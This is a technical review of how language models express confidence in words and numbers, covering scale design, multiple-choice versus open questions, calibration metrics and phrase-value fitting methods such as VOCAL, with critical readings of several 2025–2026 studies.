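Suppose a model uses the five labels equally often, and its labels never contradict its numbers. Suppose also that it gives only two numbers, a high one in 87.5 percent of cases and a low one in the rest, and that all the low ones fall on questions it labels "no idea". The two formats then agree as well as they can, but their Spearman correlation is only 0.53, because two values can't reproduce the order of five labels. The real limit was probably higher, since the real numbers varied more and a model can distinguish 90 from 95 and 100, but Ghosh and colleagues' standard was still harder to meet than it looks.

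But the high numbers don't explain everything. The observed correlation between numbers and labels was 0.126, far below 0.53, and the correlation of 0.247 between labels and the decision to pass doesn't involve the numbers.

Random variation would also lower the correlations. If a model gives a somewhat different label each time an evaluator rephrases the prompt, that label can't agree perfectly with anything else. For ordinary correlations, the usual formula is:

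observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one format × reliability of the other)

A format's reliability here is its correlation with a reworded version of itself. If both formats have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation can't exceed 0.5. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.126, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.126, and formats that noisy would be of little use. Ghosh and colleagues compared the formats with each other but not with reworded versions, so it is unknown how much noise lowered the correlation.

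The result may not apply to larger models. All five models belong to one family and have at most 7 billion parameters, and the correlations pool their results, so they could hide a fairly consistent 7B model among less consistent small ones. Unusually, the base model nearly always chose "certain" or "no idea" from the five labels, although it followed the required format at least 99 percent of the time.

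### Free numbers cluster too

Larger and newer models also mostly use a few high numbers when they can choose any. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their certainty on several numerical scales. The questions came from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), GSM8K, and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings.

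Dai and Wang's main measure of discrimination, meta-d′, divides the answers into those with high and low stated certainty:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers rated high) − z(share of wrong answers rated high)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. If a model gives high certainty to 84 percent of its right answers and 16 percent of its wrong ones, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so meta-d′ is about 2. If it gives high certainty equally often to both, meta-d′ is 0.

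| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Right at that number | meta-d′, 0–5 | meta-d′, 0–20 | meta-d′, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
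| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 |

These results make stating certainty freely look more like choosing it from a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 100 in two out of three answers, so its freely stated numbers carry less detail than a seven-phrase list could. An evaluator who replaces percentages with phrases may lose very little precision.

All six models did best on the 0–20 scale, and Dai and Wang recommend it over the 0–100 scale. The gain is small, between 0.03 and 0.12, and may depend on how they divided the answers. They rescaled every number to run from 0 to 1 and counted certainty as high above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second version. With the 0.9 cut-off, a 19 on the 0–20 scale counts as high, as does a 95 on the 0–100 scale. But a 9 on the 0–10 scale and a 4 on the 0–5 scale count as low, along with a 0, which may partly explain why these coarser scales did worse.

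The measured improvement in calibration from using a 0–20 scale instead of a 0–100 scale also depends on how the evaluator bins the answers. On MMLU, with bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.054 on the 0–20 scale and 0.082 on the 0–100 scale. When Dai and Wang put the same number of answers in each bin, the values were 0.048 and 0.051, so nearly all of the improvement disappeared. The same happened with Llama 4 Maverick.

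The exact figures need confirmation from another team. For all six models, the share right at the most common number falls by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, a pattern that separate measurements would rarely produce. The clustering is better supported, since Ghosh and colleagues also found it in other models.

### Moving the ends of the scale

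If a model's number reflects how certain it is, the number should change when the scale does. Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant complete certainty. On that scale, a model that is 75 percent sure should write 90, and one that is 50 percent sure should write 80.

Instead, the models' answers clustered even more tightly near the top. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3.1 percent of the range, or just over one point out of 40. Meta-d′ fell for every model, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2. Raising the bottom of the scale to only 20 made little difference.

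Some of this fall may again be due to the cut-off. On a scale from 60 to 100, a 95 becomes (95 − 60) ÷ 40 = 0.875, which no longer counts as high. So if a model habitually writes 95 and the evaluator rescales it, the score drops even though the model's certainty has not changed.

Unusual ranges had a similar effect. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but each model chose one of those seven in 58 to 68 percent of its answers. Qwen3-30B went clearly outside the range in 21 percent of its answers. Even replacing 100 with 97 at the top slightly lowered every model's meta-d′. Dai and Wang suggest that the models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. They also found that the token probabilities of two open models were concentrated on multiples of five. This supports the explanation, but doesn't rule out that the models'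 answers also reflect some real certainty, since they still separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Numbers and phrases for the same answers

The studies of scale design changed only the numbers, but Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also compared numbers with listed phrases. They had eleven models answer short factual questions, then asked in seven ways how certain each model was of the same answer. The models ranged from 7 to 123 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is unknown.

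Five of the prompts asked for a number, varying the scale or replacing "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Another prompt listed 13 phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and the last put a letter before each phrase and asked for one of the options. Xia and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers using the medians from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey.

Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's certainty across the prompts:

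robustness = 1 − average standard deviation

Robustness across the seven prompts was 0.913, so stated certainty typically varied by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction to answer the question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer for the question", and kept only the cases where the answer had the same meaning. Robustness was 0.986, a variation of one to two points. Stated certainty therefore depends much more on how an evaluator asks for it than on how the evaluator asks the question.

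Some of the 9 points come from the conversion. The highest phrase, "almost certain", converts to 0.95, so a model that answers 100 percent five times and "almost certain" twice has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If it chooses "highly likely" instead, which converts to 0.90, the standard deviation is 4.5 points. In both cases, the model's certainty may not have changed. The rest of the variation must come from larger differences between the responses.

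Xia and colleagues also checked how well the prompts agreed in a selection of models. Certainty correlated more strongly between two number prompts than between a number prompt and a phrase list. Larger models were more consistent overall, and those with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble with the lettered list. This supports the suspicion that Ghosh and colleagues' correlations would be higher in larger models, but it doesn't show how much higher, because the two studies used different formats and different measures of agreement.

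Severe failures can also occur despite an average of 0.986. When asked which element with an atomic weight of 22 has the symbol Ti, Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) gave the same answer under ten wordings of the instruction. It stated 100 percent certainty five times and 0 percent five times. The question contains an error, since 22 is titanium's atomic number, not its atomic weight. The model may have rated the answer in some cases and the faulty question in others.

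### Whether a list reduces overconfidence

A list could improve calibration if it makes a model choose a more moderate phrase. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compare percentages with a list of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They assigned the phrases evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Their main experiment used six open models and questions from MMLU.

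They put each of a question's four options into the conversation as the answer, one after another, and asked how confident the model was in it. The answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each format. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always assigned 25 percent would score 0, and one that always assigned 100 percent would score 0.75.

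| Model | Own answer, percentage | Own answer, phrase | User's answer, percentage | User's answer, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.513 | 0.441 | 0.437 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.451 | 0.394 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.654 | 0.545 | 0.461 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.329 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.713 | 0.548 | 0.592 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.677 | 0.456 | 0.362 | 0.265 |
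| Average | 0.608 | 0.501 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The phrase list gave a lower calibration error (ECE) in five of the six models, but this isn't clear evidence that it made them less overconfident. The researchers assigned "high" a value of 0.83, so a model that chose it for every option would have an ECE of 0.83 − 0.25 = 0.58. If the model wrote 95 percent for every option instead, its ECE would be 0.70. This difference of 0.12 comes entirely from the value assigned to "high", and it is slightly larger than the list's average advantage for a model's own answers. Lower phrase values would have made the list look even better.

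Neither format worked well for a model's own answers. Only one of the four options can be correct, so their certainties should add up to 100 percent. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the total averaged about 198 to 315 percent, depending on the method. Some of these models would have endorsed two or three contradictory answers to the same question.

Whether the answer seemed to be the model's own affected certainty as much as the format did. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average certainty was 26.8 points higher with listed phrases and 18.1 points higher with percentages. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 22.2 and 11.2 points. The average difference was also larger for phrases on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU without listed options, by about three points each.

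The even spacing could also explain part of this. Moving one step up the list, from "high" to "very high", adds 17 points, while moving from 95 to 100 percent adds five. Besides placing the answer differently, one prompt asked whether "your answer" was correct and the other whether "the answer" was, so the word "your" may have contributed. In either case, Kumar and colleagues' decision to attribute the answer to "a language model" probably affected the certainty they measured. An evaluator who compares two formats should describe the source of the answer the same way in both.

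### Order, letters and length

A list can also influence the choice through features unrelated to certainty. A model may pick an option because of its position or letter, or because its label is short or common. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues corrected for the length and familiarity of labels by subtracting each label's log probability without the question from its log probability with the question.

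Suppose "high" has a probability of 0.40 both with and without a question, while "somewhat high" has 0.10 with the question and 0.02 without it. The model would normally write "high". The correction selects "somewhat high" instead, because the question made that phrase five times more probable and left the probability of "high" unchanged. This keeps a habit of writing "high" from being mistaken for certainty, but the recorded phrase may differ from the one a user would see.

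In Xia and colleagues' lettered list, "i" stands for "likely" and "m" for "almost certain", so a model has to match its certainty to a phrase and then take the extra step of matching the phrase to a letter. Smaller models had trouble with this list, and the extra step may be the reason. If so, they would do better with the same phrases in the same order but without letters.

Studies also order the list differently. Kumar and colleagues put the most certain phrase first, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the least certain one first. A model that favours the first option would look too sure in the first study and too unsure in the second. Asking each question twice, once with the list in each order, would reveal this preference, and averaging the two responses would reduce its effect.

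Dai and Wang tried something similar with numbers by reversing the labels at the ends of the scale for GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Discrimination fell only slightly on both the 0–20 and the 0–100 scale. However, they tested this on just one capable model, and a list of phrases could have a different effect because its words have meanings of their own.

### Separating words from lists

When Xia et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. replaced numbers with a list of phrases, the models used words instead of digits and also chose from a list instead of producing their own response. Either change could explain a difference between the numeric and phrase results. Neither study let the models describe their certainty in their own phrases.

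A more complete experiment would ask for certainty about the same answer in four ways:

| | Model's own choice | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "87 percent" | "80 to 90 percent" |
| Phrase | "I'm pretty sure" | "Likely" |

Comparing free answers with list answers, when both use words or both use numbers, shows the effect of the list, while comparing words with numbers in the same format shows the effect of using words. Numbers from a list are also easier to interpret than phrases, because "80 to 90 percent" doesn't have to be converted from words. If a model writes 87 percent freely but picks "60 to 70 percent" from the list, no fixed table for converting phrases to numbers can explain the difference.

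An evaluator could test interpretation the same way, by asking a model what percentage "likely" means and separately asking it to choose among 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 percent. If the model answers 72 percent, it should choose 60–80. Unequal ranges would make the test stricter. With 0–50, 50–70, 70–80, 80–90 and 90–100, the right choice moves from fourth place to third, so a model that still picks the fourth option is responding to its position rather than the number.

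Free phrases are harder to compare with listed ones because the evaluator has to convert the free ones to numbers. Suppose a model writes "I'm pretty sure" and then picks "likely" from a list. Whether these disagree depends on the value of "pretty sure", which isn't in UM-Lookup. One solution is to collect the model's free phrases first and build the list from them. If the model then picks a different phrase, it isn't because the list lacked the one it wrote. The evaluator would still need to repeat each format with a slightly different prompt, because a model may also switch phrases between two free responses.

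## When the question itself is multiple-choice

Listing possible answers raises the share of questions a model gets right, even if the model knows nothing more. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses the other 40, and says "likely" every time. Without options, nearly all the guesses fail, so 60 answers are right. With four options, one guess in four succeeds, which raises the total to 70. UM-Lookup assigns "likely" a value of 0.655, so the model is overconfident by 5.5 points without options and underconfident by 4.5 points with them, although "likely" means the same to a reader in both cases.

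If the model picks at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its expected score is:

share right with options = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ k

With ten options, the same model would score 64, so two multiple-choice tests can also disagree about "likely".

A model that could tell when it was guessing should describe its guesses differently in open and multiple-choice formats. A guess at an open question is almost certainly wrong, while a guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right, which Kent called "unlikely". If the model uses the same phrase for both guesses, it is miscalibrated in at least one format.

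### What the options give away

Answer options help a model in more ways than blind guessing. If it can rule out two of the four each time, half its guesses succeed and it scores 80. It can also put each listed number into an equation to see which one fits, or start again if its own result isn't on the list.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two forms in 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 sets of questions. They measured how much the options helped beyond guessing:

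exploitation = share right with options − (share right without options × (k − 1) ÷ k + 1 ÷ k)

In the example, guessing alone gives 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.70, so a model that scored 80 percent would have an exploitation of 10 points. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model gained more than guessing could explain. Picking the option closest to a wrong result accounted for only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model (one trained to write out its steps first) was right with options and wrong without them.

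Some option lists give clues to the answer even without the question. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, Qwen3 32B still beat chance by 13 points. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance on open-ended questions only when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

Grading can widen the gap if it rejects correct free answers that are worded unexpectedly, as the automatic matching rules used by Raman and colleagues may do. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) helps check this because its graders agreed on nearly 95 percent of the free answers. Six chatbots answered the same news questions with five options and with none, giving 850 matched pairs. They were right 86.9 percent of the time with options and 70.2 to 71.1 percent without, depending on the grader. Guessing among the five options would have raised the open score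 to about 77 percent, so roughly ten points of the gap came from something else. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

Options can also lower a model's performance. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six medical cases with and without answer options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. Models passed only without options in ten of these and only with options in six. Six of the ten came from a single case about the cervical spine, which all seven models passed without options and only one passed with them, so the study can't establish which form is easier in general.

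*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models improved substantially on a theory-of-mind test when the answer options were removed, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. In the failures it describes, reasoning models tried to justify each option instead of working through the story.

All of these results concern accuracy. To stay calibrated, a model's stated certainty would have to change by as much as its accuracy does.

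### Certainty relative to the rivals

An option can be clearly better than the others without being certain to be true, as GPT-4's answer "School" in Kumar and colleagues' study illustrated. The best option can even be false. If the options for the year the Panama Canal opened are 1850, 1870, 1890 and 1910, a model that only compares them could be very sure of 1910, although the canal opened in 1914.

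Researchers can test for this by removing the right answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) did so with Jev and Liquid d1, two models for choosing from lists. Their mean confidence in the chosen option was still between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the questions. When the list included "none of the above", the models chose it 93 to 100 percent of the time if the other options were random picks from elsewhere in the dataset, but only 7 to 37 percent of the time on ECtHR, a set of European human rights cases with plausible wrong options.

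*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the correct option barely lowered their confidence, and they gave little probability to "none of the above". These results concern numerical confidence, so they don't show whether a model would also write "almost certain" about the best of four wrong answers.

### Token probability with and without options

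With options, the whole answer can be a single letter, so token probability is easy to compute. As in Kumar and colleagues' study, the evaluator divides the letter's probability by the total for all the listed letters. The raw figures are log probabilities, which the exponential function (exp) turns into ordinary ones:

p(letter) = exp(log p(letter)) ÷ sum of exp(log p) over all listed letters

Dividing by the total makes the values of the four options add up to 1 even if all four are wrong. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) therefore adds a fifth letter for "None of the above", includes it in the total, and treats a high probability for it as a sign of doubt about the whole list.

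Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice ones. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) gives three reasons: the possible answers are unlimited, correctness depends on meaning, and commercial services often hide token probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened, and it would answer "1869" with a probability of 0.45, "In 1869" with 0.25 and "It opened in 1869" with 0.10. All three wordings give the same answer, which has a total probability of 0.80, but the most probable wording has a probability of only 0.45. In a multiple-choice question, a single letter would stand for all three wordings.

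Length matters too. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so longer answers tend to score lower. Evaluators often use the geometric mean to correct for this:

average token probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.405 and their geometric mean is 0.74. The mean makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it isn't the probability that the model gives the answer or that the answer is right.

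Questions with several right answers cause a further problem because a model might divide its probability among the answers, for example between Io and Europa when asked to name a moon of Jupiter. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of right answers grew, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate while most measures of its confidence fell.

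One substitute is sampling agreement, in which the evaluator groups repeated answers by meaning and counts the answers in the largest group. Another is P(True), one of the measures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used. The evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the word "true". This is also a single-token probability, but it measures how likely the model is to label a finished answer correct, so it isn't directly comparable with the probability of choosing B.

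### Stated certainty and the answer letter

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's stated certainty with the probability of its answer letter. They used 7,870 questions in nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The model gave a letter and its certainty as a number from 0 to 1. They asked each question ten times with each of five prompt wordings, and took the most common answer and the median of each measure for each wording. The table shows the results for one wording.

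| Subject | Share right | ECE, stated number | ECE, letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.805 | 0.135 | 0.151 |
| Economics | 0.746 | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| Mathematics | 0.737 | 0.204 | 0.194 |
| Psychology | 0.732 | 0.193 | 0.245 |
| Computer science | 0.670 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| Physics | 0.627 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| History | 0.587 | 0.279 | 0.454 |
| Engineering | 0.390 | 0.492 | 0.303 |
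| Law | 0.388 | 0.472 | 0.255 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the two measures are comparable, with small differences in calibration error. That is fair for most subjects, but the difference is about 0.2 in engineering and law. In history, the difference shrinks with the other wordings.

The law result for letter probability is also doubtful, because it conflicts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between certainty and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With 39 percent of answers right, always stating 39 percent would score 0.24, but the letter probabilities scored 0.553. If certainty exceeded accuracy by a similar amount at every level, a score of 0.553 would require a gap of about 0.56, more than twice the reported calibration error of 0.255. With another wording, the Brier score and calibration error are consistent, and the calibration errors of the two methods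 are close, at 0.436 for stated numbers and 0.407 for letters. The apparent advantage of letter probability in law may therefore come from a calculation error.

Another problem is that the prompt's worked example reasons step by step and names the correct letter before giving the final answer. If GPT-4o mini does the same, the probability of the final letter mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat the letter it has already named, and can be close to 1 even when the reasoning was hesitant.

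Stated certainty changed little with the difficulty of the subject. If GPT-4o mini was overconfident at every level of certainty, its average stated certainty equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 94 percent in biology and 86 percent in law. Its accuracy differed by 42 points between the two subjects, but its stated certainty differed by only about eight.

Zong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini 14,267 short, open factual questions from PopQA and compared its stated numbers with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The correlation was about 0.54, and both measures had a calibration error of around 0.4. The model got about 38 percent of the answers right, almost the same share as in law, but the calibration error of its stated numbers was higher in law. This difference doesn't show that options raise certainty, because the questions differed and the PopQA prompt let the model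 say "I don't know" before making a guess.

### Adding options to the same questions

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had nine models answer the same questions twice, first without options and then with the right answer and three wrong ones in random order. Each time, the models stated their certainty as a number. GPT-4o mini wrote the wrong options and judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, with a column for the score expected from guessing alone.

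| Model | Right without options | Expected from guessing | Right with options | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 51.4% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 40.3% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 34.5% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 31.3% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| QwQ 32B | 7.6% | 30.7% | 51.7% | 0.680 | 0.253 |
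| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 30.0% | 50.3% | 0.631 | 0.285 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 29.2% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 29.1% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 28.6% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

Every model scored 15 to 25 points higher than expected from guessing. Some of this gain probably comes from knowledge too weak to produce the answer but strong enough to recognise it. Some may come from GPT-4o mini having written wrong options that were easy to rule out.

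Calibration error fell sharply in all nine models. Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where considering alternative answers makes people less overconfident. If the same effect explained the improvement here, the models' stated certainty should have fallen. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives an average stated certainty of about 70 to 89 percent without options and 77 to 82 percent with them. It fell by about nine points in Llama 3 70B, rose by about nine in Llama 4 Scout, and changed less in the others. Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, so calibration improved mainly because more answers were right.

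These averages are estimates. If Chhikara left refusals out of the calibration error, the averages without options would be up to three points higher, which is too little to change the conclusion.

The design also shows the model the right answer along with the wrong ones, so it can't separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of seeing the right answer. An evaluator could separate them by having the model commit to an answer, showing it competing answers, and then asking again how certain it is of its original answer.

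On TriviaQA, where the questions were easier, options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7 to 95.6 percent, but its ECE also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always stated 100 percent would have an ECE of only about 0.045 at that accuracy. Nearly half of GPT-4o's calibration error, or more, must come from answers where its stated certainty was too low. The options also misled some models. Llama 3.1 8B got 119 questions right only with options, but 57 right only without them.

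### What a matched test with phrases would need

These comparisons of stated certainty all use numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used phrases from a list on MMLU, both with and without options, but their aim was to compare a model's own answers with a user's. Yeh and colleagues asked models to hedge in words on MMLU with options and on SQuAD 2.0 without them. The SQuAD prompt also includes a background text, so the two sets differ in more than whether they have options.

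A matched test needs questions that make sense without their options. *Shared Doubt* (2026) rates questions on this from 1 to 10, with "Oxygen is used:" at the bottom and "Calculate 15 × 12" at the top. Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions after removing those that referred to the options or weren't complete sentences.

The evaluator should also ask about certainty in the same way in both formats, because changing the certainty prompt along with the format would mix their effects. *CritiCal* (2025) tested five models and found that certainty about a specific answer was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while uncertainty about the question as a whole was better calibrated on open ones. The two formats used different questions, so the cause is unclear.

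The most informative cases would be those where the model gives the same answer in both formats. If it writes "probably 1869" without options and then chooses 1869 as "almost certain" from a list, the answer is equally right both times, so lucky guesses can't explain the change of phrase. The greater certainty might still be justified. If the model's second choice was 1867 and the list omits it, the list has ruled out the main alternative. Including the second choice among the options would remove that clue.

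## Fitting phrase values to a model's own accuracy

An evaluator can also set a phrase's value after checking the model's answers. If a model marks 100 answers "likely" and 80 of them are right, "likely" gets a value of 0.80 for that model:

fitted value = right answers with the phrase ÷ all answers with the phrase

A user can judge from this value how far to trust the model's next "likely" answer to a similar question, whatever the word means to people. But the value can't show whether the model's wording misleads people. If only 40 percent of a model's "almost certain" answers are right, the phrase gets a value of 0.40 and the model counts as well calibrated, although most readers would expect more than twice that accuracy.

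### Survey values against fitted values

The approach goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration*, which compared two ways of assigning values to the same phrases. Five models from 2023 or earlier gave a short answer to each question and picked a phrase from a list. The questions were 1,000 each from TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and 817 from TruthfulQA. The first method gave each phrase its median value from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey. The second gave each phrase the share of answers that were right when the model used it. That share was calculated on four-fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth had been tested. The table gives the ECE for both methods.

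| Model | TriviaQA, survey | TriviaQA, fitted | SciQ, survey | SciQ, fitted | TruthfulQA, survey | TruthfulQA, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.306 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.241 | 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.253 | 0.089 | 0.443 | 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.381 | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.376 | 0.047 |

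Fitting lowered the calibration error in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where the survey values were already only about five points off.

Phrases with a low error after fitting may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper's measure of discrimination is the share of right answers among those the model is most certain about, averaged over every possible cut-off. Fitting lowered this score in 13 of the 15 cases, most for Claude 2 on TruthfulQA, where it fell from 0.530 to 0.446. The score depends on how the phrases rank the answers, so the survey's order usually worked better than one learned from several hundred answers. Some of the drop may come from testing the fitted values on smaller batches of questions.

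A simpler correction sometimes does as well as fitting each phrase. Temperature scaling adjusts all the survey values with one fitted number, β:

new value = v^β ÷ (v^β + (1 − v)^β)

For GPT-4 on SciQ, this reduced the error from 0.148 to 0.024, slightly below the 0.028 from fitting every phrase. On TruthfulQA, it reduced the error only to 0.151, compared with 0.082 from fitting every phrase. One reason may be that no positive β can move a value from above 0.5 to below it. If a model is wrong in most of its "likely" answers, temperature scaling can't lower the value of "likely" to match the model's accuracy.

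Rare phrases need a rule of their own. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, a phrase kept its survey value if the model used it in less than 1/N of the N calibration questions, which in practice means never. A single use was therefore enough to set a phrase to 0 or 1. An evaluator could avoid this by treating the survey value as if it were a number of earlier answers, m:

blended value = (right answers + m × survey value) ÷ (uses + m)

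With m = 10, an "almost certain" that appears once, on a wrong answer, drops from 0.95 to 0.86 instead of to 0.

### VOCAL, step by step

Counting right answers per phrase works when each answer has only one phrase. Free-form answers often have several, and Duan and colleagues developed a method called VOCAL for that case. It produces a table like their UM-Lookup, but learns the values from one model's answers.

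They prompted the model with five worked examples and a list of certainty phrases, as described earlier, and recorded the phrases in each answer and whether the answer was right. They did this for 300 training questions from each of six sets, and tested the result on 1,000 other questions from the same set. As with UM-Lookup, an answer's value v is the average of its phrases' values. VOCAL looks for the phrase values that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is:

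loss = −log(v) if the answer is right, −log(1 − v) if it is wrong

A high value adds little to the loss when the answer is right and a lot when it is wrong. Suppose a phrase appears alone in ten answers, eight of them right. The total loss is 5.26 if the phrase's value is 0.7, 5.00 at 0.8 and 5.45 at 0.9. The loss is always lowest when the value equals the share of right answers, so for answers with one phrase, minimizing cross-entropy gives the same value as counting. When two phrases occur in the same answer, the method uses the other answers containing each phrase to separate their effects.

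To steady the values of rare phrases, Duan and colleagues added a penalty for giving similar phrases different values:

penalty = γ × sum over pairs of phrases of similarity × (difference in value)²

They set γ to 0.005. Their default measure of similarity is the share of "3-grams" that two phrases have in common. For phrases this short, that must mean sequences of three characters, so it measures spelling rather than meaning. "Likely" has four such sequences and "unlikely" has the same four plus two more, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. "Very likely" has nine, including the same four, so its similarity to "likely" is only 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44. "Probable" shares none with "likely". The penalty therefore pulls "likely" harder towards its opposite than towards "very likely", and not at all towards its synonym.

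This may hardly matter in practice because the penalty is weak. With 300 training answers and one phrase per answer, two or three wrong answers are enough to push a phrase's value to zero, even if another phrase that shares nearly half its sequences has a value of 1. This is consistent with the values for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where "would suspect" ended up at 0.998 and "suspect" at 0.001.

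### What the fit gained

VOCAL gave a higher AUROC than UM-Lookup across the models and question sets. The clearest case was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. But reversing UM-Lookup's ranking would have done about as well, giving an AUROC of 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

Duan and colleagues also compared VOCAL with two measures that use the token probabilities of a single answer. VOCAL had the highest AUROC in five of six comparisons. On SciQ with GPT-4o, it scored 0.700, against 0.663 for the better of the two. The exception was TriviaQA with GPT-4o, where VOCAL scored 0.573 against 0.575. Methods that sample five answers and measure how far they agree performed better against VOCAL, and several beat it on TriviaQA. These methods need more computation for every new question, whereas VOCAL needs labelled answers once.

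The method works better with more labelled answers. When Duan and colleagues raised the training set from 100 to 500 questions, AUROC rose from about 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.60. Their standard 300 questions are therefore probably too few for the method to perform at its best.

### Does "very likely" mean "uncertain" to GPT-4o?

The title of the paper by Duan and colleagues suggests that it does. They base the claim on the values VOCAL fitted to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ:

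| Phrase | Fitted value, GPT-4o | UM-Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

These figures may not be probabilities. If they are, GPT-4o was wrong nearly every time it wrote "likely" and in about two-thirds of its "very likely" answers. The reason for doubt is that every value in the full table of 23 phrases is a multiple of 1/31, such as 11/31 for "very likely" and 21/31 for "almost certain". If the values were shares of right answers, GPT-4o would have had to use each of these phrases some multiple of 31 times in 300 answers. An optimiser that adjusts values gradually wouldn't normally produce only multiples of 1/31 either. In the table for GPT-3.5 Turbo on SciQ, every value is a multiple of 1/25.

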